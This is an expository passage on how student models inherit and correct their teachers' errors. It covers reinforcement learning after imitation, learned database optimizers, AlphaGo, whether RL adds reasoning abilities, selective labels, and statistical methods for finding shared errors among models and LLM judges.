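A student can also gain new information by acting and seeing what happens, so builders often add reinforcement learning as a second stage after imitation. The student starts with the behaviour it copied and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns a better reward than average. AggreVaTe and LOLS also learn from measured outcomes, but they need the teacher to finish some of the runs. Ordinary reinforcement learning works even when the teacher is no longer available.

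In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) train a learner using recordings of the situations an expert passed through and the learner's own rewards. The learner uses a confidence measure to choose when to follow the expert and when to rely on its own experience. It earned up to 130% more reward than a standard method with no expert, and it could outperform a flawed expert.

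A student learns from real outcomes only about the actions it tries. Suppose a student has inherited a policy of driving into closed ramps, and the builder now penalises it for doing so. The penalty doesn't show what would have happened if the car had stopped. If the student never stops, every attempt gets the same penalty, none is better than average, and the student learns nothing.

### How long a better action can stay hidden

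A cloned student rarely gives an action a probability of exactly zero. Suppose it stops at 1 in 10,000 closed ramps. The chance that it has stopped at least once after *n* of them is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^n$$

| Chance of having seen the better action | Closed ramps needed |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 6,932 |
| 95% | 29,956 |
| 99% | 46,050 |

If the car meets a closed ramp on one trip in a hundred, it needs about 3 million trips for a 95% chance of at least one success. One success isn't enough, because the average update is proportional to the student's probability of choosing the successful action, as it was for rare errors in distillation.

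Imitation made the better action rare. A beginner that chose between "stop" and "go" at random would have a 97% chance of stopping at least once at its first five closed ramps. But it would seldom reach those ramps, because on a trip with 20 two-way decisions it would get them all right only about once in a million trips. A cloned student that is right 95% of the time at each decision does so on 36% of trips. Starting from the inherited behaviour, or seed, therefore speeds up learning for most of the task but slows the correction of the seed's own mistakes.

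A builder can force some variety by making the student act at random in 1% of its decisions. The student then stops at about 0.5% of closed ramps, and the 95% mark falls to about 600 ramps. But the car also acts at random in 1% of its decisions everywhere else.

### Two database planners

Database queries allow seeded and unseeded systems to be compared on a task with a clear outcome. A query that counts the romance films with the keyword "love" has to combine several tables, and a database can do this in many orders and by several methods. Every valid plan for combining them gives the same answer, but one may take seconds and another days. Experts usually spend years refining the optimizer, the program that chooses the plan.

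The learned optimizer in *Neo* (2019) started from plans made by PostgreSQL, an open-source database. The database ran these plans, and a neural network learned to predict how long a plan would take. Neo then searched for the plan with the shortest predicted time, ran it, and retrained the network with the result added to its records. On the Join Order Benchmark, a set of 113 queries about films, Neo's plans for unseen queries eventually took 60% as long as PostgreSQL's.

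In one case, Neo corrected a consistent error in the PostgreSQL optimizer that trained it. PostgreSQL's optimizer treats the conditions in a query as independent, so it estimated that a search for "love" among romance films would return almost no results, and it chose a method suited to very small results. Neo learned to use a different method, which made the query 60% faster. It also learned to ignore PostgreSQL's size estimates in queries with more than three joins, where they tend to be poor. Some other queries got slower, one by 8.5 seconds.

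Neo's developers also tried training it from scratch. Since a bad plan can run for hours, they stopped plans after a limit such as five minutes. But a seven-minute plan and a week-long plan received the same score, so Neo couldn't learn that the first was better. After more than three weeks, it still hadn't matched the seeded version.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2022), in *Balsa*, found a way to do without expert plans. Their system first practises in a simulator that scores a plan by adding up the estimated sizes of all its intermediate results. It then runs real plans, stops those that take too long compared with the best so far, and explores only among plans that it already expects to be good. After a few hours, its plans for unseen queries on the same benchmark ran 1.7 times as fast as PostgreSQL's and 1.9 times as fast as those of a commercial database. (The simulator's size estimates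 came from PostgreSQL, so Balsa wasn't wholly free of the older system, but making the estimates less accurate had little effect.)

Neo's code isn't public, so Yang and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison. On unseen queries, Balsa consistently beat PostgreSQL, while the rebuilt Neo's median run time fluctuated between one and five times PostgreSQL's. This doesn't show that the seed harmed Neo, because the two systems also differed in how they explored, retrained and handled slow plans.

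Another experiment changed only Balsa's preparation before it ran real queries. After learning from PostgreSQL's detailed cost formula, Balsa matched PostgreSQL on the training queries in about 0.3 hours. It took 1.4 hours after learning from the simple simulator and 3.8 hours with no preparation. The version that learned from PostgreSQL's formula also finished slightly ahead, so inheriting that formula's estimates apparently did not hold Balsa back. The version with no preparation learned the training queries but was unreliable on new ones.

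An independent evaluation, *Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?* (Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger, 2024), reversed the ranking. It divided the queries into training and test sets in several ways and counted planning time as well as running time. PostgreSQL generally did best. On the easiest kind of division, it executed the test queries in around 30 seconds, while the rebuilt Neo took 93 and Balsa 134. On two of three random divisions, both learned systems came close to PostgreSQL. Because the results depend so much on the choice of test queries, neither evaluation establishes which starting point is better. *RELOAD* (2026), which presents a rival system, also reports that Balsa and other learned optimizers failed to match PostgreSQL on a different benchmark.

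Hong and Marcus (2026), in *Can Learned Query Optimizers Adapt Across DBMS Architectures?*, moved Balsa to DuckDB, a newer analytical database. On unseen queries, it was up to 1.29 times as fast as DuckDB's built-in optimizer, a smaller gain than on PostgreSQL. They also changed how Balsa learns from interrupted plans. Earlier systems recorded a plan stopped after one minute as taking one minute, even if it would have run for five. The new version treats one minute as a lower limit on the plan's running time, which made training more stable.

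In *Neo, 6 years and 600 citations later* (2025), Ryan Marcus, one of Neo's developers, explains why such systems have been hard to use in practice. Neo would slow the slowest queries by minutes to cut a few seconds from the average. Engineers also don't want a query that ran quickly yesterday to become slow today because the optimizer is exploring. Marcus and colleagues' next system, Bao, therefore kept the existing optimizer and learned only how to steer it. According to *Bao* (2020), Neo finds better plans when the queries and data are stable, but can't overtake Bao when the workload keeps changing. Microsoft and Meta adopted Bao to a limited extent and tested new plans offline first, so the version that reached users still relied on the existing optimizer and didn't keep them waiting while it explored.

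### Go with and without human games

In Go, a bad move wastes only computing time. DeepMind's AlphaGo, described in *Nature* in 2016, first learned from about 30 million positions to predict human moves, and got 57% right. It then played against earlier versions of itself, and the improved network beat the imitative one in more than 80% of games. Yet AlphaGo's search worked better with moves suggested by the imitative network. The developers attributed this to people considering a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning had concentrated on a single best one.

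AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with random moves and the rules of Go. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design and a better learning method, so the result doesn't by itself show that training on human games had held AlphaGo back.

AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, because it used the same design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. However, Master also used hand-made input features, so the human games were not the only difference. DeepMind also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's design purely to imitate human players, and AlphaGo Zero overtook it within a day. But DeepMind did not go on to train that network through self-play, so this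 result compares self-play with imitation and doesn't show how starting from human games affects later learning.

These matches show that a program can reach superhuman strength without human games. To measure the seed's effect, DeepMind would have had to run the same system twice with the same features and computing budget, changing only the starting weights.

Systems that learn without a teacher can have blind spots too. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, learned by self-play, but in 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games. The opponent lured KataGo into building circular groups of stones. KataGo misjudged the danger to these groups, probably because such positions had rarely come up in its own games.

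### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Language models first learn to imitate human text. Many then receive reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Researchers disagree about whether this second stage adds abilities or only makes the model more likely to use abilities it already had. If it adds none, training on outcomes cannot fix a blind spot where the starting model never gives the right answer.

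Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, made the best-known case for the sceptical view. They gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts.

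As in majority-vote training, a higher average can hide such a loss. Suppose a starting model solves each of two problems in 1% of attempts. With 256 attempts per problem, it has a 92% chance of solving each at least once. If training raises the first rate to 60% and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy rises from 1% to 30%, but the model can now solve only one of the problems.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied why reinforcement learning raised a small Qwen3 model's accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the starting model write the answers but used the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This replaced about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Making the starting model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, was enough to recover 35%.

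At 256 attempts, the starting and trained models each solved about 61% of the problems, as the sceptics would predict, but the two combined solved 67.5%. So the trained model's choices were more useful than its own answers showed. This doesn't prove that it learned solutions the starting model could never produce.

The strongest experiment on the other side used a task the starting model couldn't do. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted a puzzle game about sorting robots and invented a new programming language for it, so no model could have seen solutions during pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model solved none of 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. Plain reinforcement learning, which rewarded only complete solutions, made no progress.

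They then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed. The rate of complete solutions stayed below 1%, but that was enough for them to switch back to the stricter reward. The success rate barely changed for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly, and the final model solved the whole test set.

The model's failure in all 12,800 attempts in this test doesn't prove that its chance of success was zero. A model that succeeded once in 10,000 attempts would have a 28% chance of the same result. But at that rate, Sun and colleagues' training, which made 768 attempts per step, would have a 95% chance of producing a success within 39 steps. The failure of plain training therefore suggests that the true rate was lower. Partial credit mattered because it let the model learn before its first complete solution. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026)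 likewise finds that sufficiently detailed and correct rewards can teach behaviour that the starting model almost never shows.

Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a new ability. Suppose a problem needs five steps and a model gets each right 10% of the time. It solves the problem once in 100,000 attempts on average, so 1,024 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If practice on simpler problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the problem 59% of the time, even though it only got better at steps it could already sometimes do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that improving the parts a model can already solve can create new abilities. However, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that models with the separate skills didn't learn to combine them unless they had first seen some examples of combination.

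Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they could control everything the models had seen. The models first learned problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length raised single-attempt accuracy, but not the share solved within 128 attempts. Reinforcement learning on slightly longer problems, with 11 to 14 operations, raised that share by up to 42 percentage points. It also transferred the skill to the same arithmetic in a different context if that context made up 1% of the earlier training data, but not if it made up 0% or 0.1%.

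Much larger models may follow a similar pattern. *Ring-Zero* (2026) found that the share of problems a trillion-parameter model could solve within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while single-attempt accuracy kept climbing. However, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) cites work in which agents acting over many turns did exceed their starting model's limits.

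These results suggest that practice can fix an inherited blind spot if the student sometimes behaves correctly, or if the reward gives credit for partial progress. For example, a builder might reward a car for slowing down near a closed ramp before it has ever stopped at one. The other option is to bring back a teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds a few worked solutions for problems just beyond the model's reach, then continues with reinforcement learning. Those solutions can contain errors of their own.

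### Records that hide outcomes

Often a learned system can't try out its own decisions and has only records of outcomes under the old system. If a lending rule refused everyone in a certain group, the records show which other borrowers repaid or defaulted, but not whether the refusals were mistakes. If the builder fills the gaps with the old rule's predictions as pseudo-labels, the rule will appear to have been right.

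Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the selective labels problem in 2017. One of their main examples was bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss their court date only if a judge releases them. The judge may also use information that is missing from the records. Suppose the judge considers half of the defendants with similar files reliable, and 10% of that half would miss their court date if released, compared with 50% of the other half. If the judge releases only the first half, the records show that 10% of released defendants missed their date. A model trained on those records might release everyone with a similar file, and 30% would miss their date.

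One method for evaluating a model uses the differences between judges. If courts assign cases at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants. The researcher takes the cases of the most lenient judge, who released, say, 90% of defendants, and lets the model detain the riskiest of those released until only 80% of all the defendants remain free. The judge released everyone in this remaining group, so their outcomes are on record, and the researcher can compare their failure rate with that of a judge who released 80%. The method can't evaluate a model that would release people whom even the most lenient judge detained. If every judge refused to release a group, researchers can't use the differences between judges to learn how that group would have behaved.

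Decisions can also distort future records. Ensign and colleagues modelled this for predictive policing in 2018. Suppose two areas have equal crime, but the police have recorded 60 incidents in the first and 40 in the second. Each day a program sends a patrol to one area, with a probability equal to that area's share of the records, and the police add any crime the patrol finds. The first area gets more patrols, so the police record more crime there. Its expected share of the records stays at 60% however long this continues. If one area has even slightly more crime than the other, the program eventually sends almost every patrol there.

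Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to count a discovery for less where a patrol was more likely to go. In the example, the police could keep a discovery from the first area with probability 0.4 and one from the second with probability 0.6. With *λ* as the chance that a patrol finds a crime, the two areas then add records at the same rate:

$$0.6\times\lambda\times0.4 = 0.4\times\lambda\times0.6$$

The weights change as the shares change, and the records move toward equality. Reports from residents also weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the police go, but in this model they don't remove it. The correction works only if patrols sometimes visit both areas, since no weight can recover what happened in a place the police never went.

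A more direct remedy is to make random exceptions. A lender could approve a small random share of the applicants whom its rule would refuse. Suppose a repaid loan earns $100 and a default loses $1,000, so lending is profitable if fewer than 9.1% of borrowers default. If the lender makes 400 of these loans and the true default rate is 6%, the measured rate will usually be within about 2.3 points of that, which is low enough for the lender to conclude that the refusals were a mistake. Each further loan to the group would then earn $34 on average.

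If the true rate is 20%, the lender loses about $48,000, and about 80 people default on loans that the old rule would have denied them. In bail decisions, releasing a defendant at random could lead to a crime, which is a reason to use existing differences between judges instead.

Even a successful trial of this kind can leave a smaller blind spot uncorrected. If 1% of the refused applicants have an unusual type of income that the lender misjudges, only about four of the 400 loans will go to them.

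## Testing a student for its teacher's errors

The lender's trial included only about four applicants with the unusual type of income, too few to show that the old rule misjudged them. A builder who tests a student for inherited errors has the same problem, because cases in a teacher's blind spots are often rare. The builder also needs answers from a source other than the teacher, such as recorded outcomes, a program that checks solutions, or experts who look at the original evidence. If the teacher labels the test, every inherited error is marked correct, as in the 1,000-scene example.

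### Label enough cases

If a type of case makes up a share *p* of all inputs, the chance that *n* random cases include none of that type is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

If closed ramps appear in one scene in a thousand, the builder has to label about 3,000 random scenes for a 95% chance of including at least one. But a single wrong answer on a closed ramp could be a random error. The builder needs about 15,700 scenes for the same chance of including at least ten closed ramps.

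If a student makes no mistakes on 3,000 random scenes, the builder can be 95% confident that its overall error rate is below 0.1%. The student could still fail in every scene with a closed ramp, provided that fewer than one scene in a thousand has one.

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) describes a test that failed this way. A language model wrote programs to simulate a moving object, and an automatic check compared each program with a random sample of recorded movements. The object occasionally hit a wall, but 20 of the 40 samples (50%) included no movement involving the wall, roughly in line with the predicted 60%. A program written from such a sample could pass the check perfectly and still lead to worse results than acting at random. When the sample did include the wall, the model wrote either the correct rule or a makeshift patch, and the check rejected every patch.

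Nor can a builder assume that a rare gap costs little. Li and Cai calculate the cost of using random ground-truth labels to decide how much weight to give each of several teachers. In the worst case, with no noise in the labels, a type of input with share *p* adds

$$p\,B^2(1-p)^n$$

to the expected squared error, where *B* is the largest size that the unknown right answer can have on that type. The last factor is the chance that the labels miss the type altogether. If rarer types have larger stakes, so that *B*² grows in proportion to 1/*p*, a missed type costs the same however rare it is.

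### Search where failures are likely

A builder who already suspects that the student mishandles closed ramps can search the driving logs for them and label 100. If the student gets them all right, its error rate on closed ramps is probably below 3%.

Failures that nobody suspects are harder to find. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes roughly 10 million random tests. They found a method that needs fewer tests for school mathematics templates with interchangeable names and numbers, where failures clustered heavily on particular values. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 82% of the failures on one template came from problems in which two sevenths of the golf balls were blue. In one of them, the model calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In similar examples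 from two other models, a single value accounted for 81% and 86% of failures.

The method first chooses every value equally often, then shifts after each round toward the values that appeared in failures. To estimate the true failure rate, it weights each failure by how often ordinary sampling would choose that problem compared with how often the method chose it. A failure on a problem chosen ten times as often as in ordinary sampling therefore counts as one tenth of a failure. The method needed up to 156 times fewer runs than random testing to reach the same precision.

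The clustering became stronger when the researchers took a majority vote over more answers, because voting removed the random errors and left the systematic ones. But the method only works if the builder can generate the inputs and check the answers. It also needs some failures in the early rounds, because without them it has nothing to shift toward and keeps sampling at random.

### Review disagreements

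The teacher and student in the 1,000-scene example disagree on 50 scenes. By labelling only those, a builder would find all 25 of the student's corrections and all 25 of its new errors. Such reviews showed that the network trained on CheXpert's rules improved on them slightly. GraphCast's disagreements with its training record led researchers to the false temperature jumps over Ethiopia.

But none of the 70 inherited errors are among those 50 scenes. Write *f* for the truth, *c* for an error that both systems share, and *e* for each system's separate error. The difference between their outputs is

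$$(f+c+e_{\text{teacher}})-(f+c+e_{\text{student}})=e_{\text{teacher}}-e_{\text{student}}$$

An error that the student and teacher share cancels out when their outputs are compared. Li and Cai show that comparing more systems does not help if they all share the error. If three systems recommended 51, 52 and 53 km/h for a bend, you could not tell from their answers whether the right speed was 52 or 42 km/h.

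A third system can expose the inherited errors that it doesn't share. Suppose it is 90% accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the other two systems' mistakes. It would disagree with them on about 63 of the 70 inherited errors, and on about 88 of the 880 scenes that both got right. The builder would label these 151 additional scenes and find nine tenths of the inherited errors. If the third system instead repeated 60% of the inherited errors, it would expose only 28 of them.

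### Measure shared mistakes beyond chance

Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two accurate systems agree often just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure called CAPA, written *κ*, that corrects for this. For multiple-choice questions with *m* options,

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{m-1}$$

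The observed agreement, *c*_obs, is the average chance that the two systems would give the same answer if each sampled from its own probabilities. *p̄*₁ and *p̄*₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option. The expected agreement, *c*_exp, is how often two unrelated systems with the same accuracies would agree if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A *κ* of 0 means the two systems agree only as often as expected, and 1 means they always agree.

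Suppose each of the 1,000 scenes has four possible actions and every system assigns probability 1 to one of them. The table compares the teacher with its student and with an unrelated system.

| | Student | Unrelated system |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy (the teacher's is 90%) | 90.5% | 90% |
| Agreement with the teacher | 95% | 82% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 81.8% | 81.3% |
| *κ* | 0.73 | 0.04 |

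Both systems agree with the teacher most of the time, but only the student shares many of its mistakes. To find out how many of these shared mistakes came from the teacher, the builder should calculate *κ* for another student trained without it. The builder should also calculate *κ* separately for each important type of scene, because one shared blind spot that covers a thousandth of all scenes changes the overall *κ* by only about 0.005.

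*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) gives a simpler measure, the number of cases that both systems get wrong divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. For the teacher and student this is 75 out of 120, or 63%. It would be about 5% if their errors were unrelated. Unlike *κ*, this measure counts two different wrong answers to the same case as a shared error.

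Goel and colleagues used *κ* to study language models that grade other models. Nine judges decided whether 39 models had answered questions correctly, without seeing the reference answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Much of this correlation arose because more accurate models also tended to be more similar to the judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions, 51% to 41%.

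A teacher, or a model closely related to it, is a bad judge of the teacher's student. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept wrong answers they would have given too. They also underrate more accurate models, so a student that corrected its teacher's errors would lose credit for the corrections.

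Goel and colleagues also measured how similar weak supervisors and stronger students were before training, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The students gained more when they differed more from their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy.

To see where the gains came from, Goel and colleagues compared each student with a copy trained on ground truth. The student was right on 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong and the copy got right, and on 42.2% of those that the supervisor got right and the copy got wrong. They take the second figure as a sign that students also gain knowledge that only the supervisor had, though ordinary variation between training runs could account for part of that figure.

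### Choose checkers that fail differently

Using a model from another company does not guarantee independent errors. In a comparison of 71 language models, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33% agreement. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same trend among 130 models.

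Models from different companies also make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1–0.3 between people.

A majority vote among such models can therefore be less accurate than the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

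Unanimous agreement among models is better evidence of a correct answer in some subjects than in others. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models from different families never agreed on a wrong answer to any of 530 mathematics problems, but they did on 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions. Four of those six were genuine errors, each caused by a convention or rule of thumb that all the models shared.

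Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, convert correlated errors into an equivalent number of independent judges. For *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation *ρ*,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The errors of ten judges built from five small open models had a correlation of 0.206, which makes the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each 91–93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Mistakes in the reference answers could explain part of this, because every judge that answers correctly is then marked wrong. Adding random mistakes to the reference answers barely changed the correlation among the small judges,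 but such mistakes would probably matter more for judges that are rarely wrong.

The errors of leading and small models had a correlation of only 0.07. A panel of six leading and five small models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six leading models alone. But on one dataset, the panel's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models. A weaker model can therefore help flag cases for review even when including its vote would make the final decision worse.

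Even a different kind of model may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to identify which mistakes the judges share before relying on their agreement.

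### Sample the student's answers

Builders often test language models with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. This can hide an inherited error completely. If a student has a 20% chance of ending a list too early, greedy decoding will always continue the list, so the test will miss an error that appears in one in five of the sampled answers users receive.

In *ErrOPD*, the Qwen3 students that ended 13.4% of their sampled lists early after forward-KL training still produced valid lists 99.7% of the time under greedy decoding. The Qwen3 students that picked up the error under reverse KL because they already made it occasionally produced valid greedy lists at least 98.8% of the time. Greedy tests partly revealed the error in other model families. Validity fell to 91.5–94.3% for Llama and 89.2–91.0% for Olmo, where the highest possible score was 95.3%.

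The teacher needs the same test before distillation. The ErrOPD teacher added a sentence after 14.4% of its database queries under sampling, but after none of 500 under greedy decoding.

The 3/*p* rule applies to samples too. Twenty-one independent samples give a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs 13.4% of the time, but seeing one that occurs 0.1% of the time with the same chance takes about 3,000. Greedy tests are still necessary, because a student that gives "go" an 80% probability at closed ramps makes the mistake every time under greedy decoding.

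Builders can also hide an error by leaving failed outputs out of the score. ErrOPD examined 13 groups of saved student versions, each containing both healthy and failing ones. Choosing the version with the best score on readable lists picked a failing one in 62% of groups, compared with 30% for a random choice. When unreadable lists were scored as zero, this method never picked a failing version. The 62% figure is imprecise because there were only 13 groups, but the cause is clearly that the original score didn't penalize students that often produced unreadable lists.

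### Predict where the student will fail

A builder can't label every situation in advance, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a separate model to predict an agent's blind spots and ask for help there. The training data come from an overseer who can see what the agent can't. The overseer either demonstrates the task or watches the agent and corrects unacceptable actions.

Both kinds of feedback need interpretation. As with the white vans, good outcomes never prove a situation safe, and when a demonstrator acts differently from the agent, both actions may be fine. The method handles this as follows:

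1. Collect all the labels for each situation as the agent perceives it.
2. Estimate how often each kind of label is misleading, and use this to infer which situations are blind spots.
3. Train a classifier to predict blind spots from the agent's observations, repeating the rare positive examples so that it doesn't learn to call everything safe.
4. Set the warning threshold so that the share of predicted blind spots matches the share in the training data.

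They tested it on two simple games with a simulated overseer. In one, the agent moved a paddle to catch fruit but could not tell that some of the fruit was dangerous. With a lenient overseer, who objected only to serious mistakes, the classifier scored an F1 of 0.52 on new situations after learning from corrections, but only 0.15 after learning from demonstrations in which the overseer also judged the agent's choice wherever it differed from the demonstrator's. The demonstrator always moved away from dangerous fruit, so the data never showed what the agent would do close to it. Feedback on random situations raised the score to 0.70, but people can't easily give that kind of feedback.

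The other game was a version of *Flappy Bird* in which flying high near copper pipes was dangerous and the agent couldn't see what the pipes were made of. With the lenient overseer, the results were:

| How the agent decided when to ask | Average reward | Share of steps on which it asked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never asked | −316 | 0% |
| Learned from demonstrations, with each difference judged | −373 | 5% |
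| Learned from demonstrations, treating every difference as an error | −186 | 23% |
| Learned from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| Always asked | 12.7 | 100% |

More precise labels made the demonstrations less useful here. Once the overseer had marked harmless differences as safe, the agent stopped asking in the early situations and then flew high, into dangerous situations that no demonstration had covered. Corrections worked best because they came from situations the agent reached itself, but the agent still did far worse than one that always asked.

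The overseer also has to recognize the old teacher's errors. A teacher that drives into closed ramps would not interrupt a student doing the same, and the classifier would learn that closed ramps are safe.
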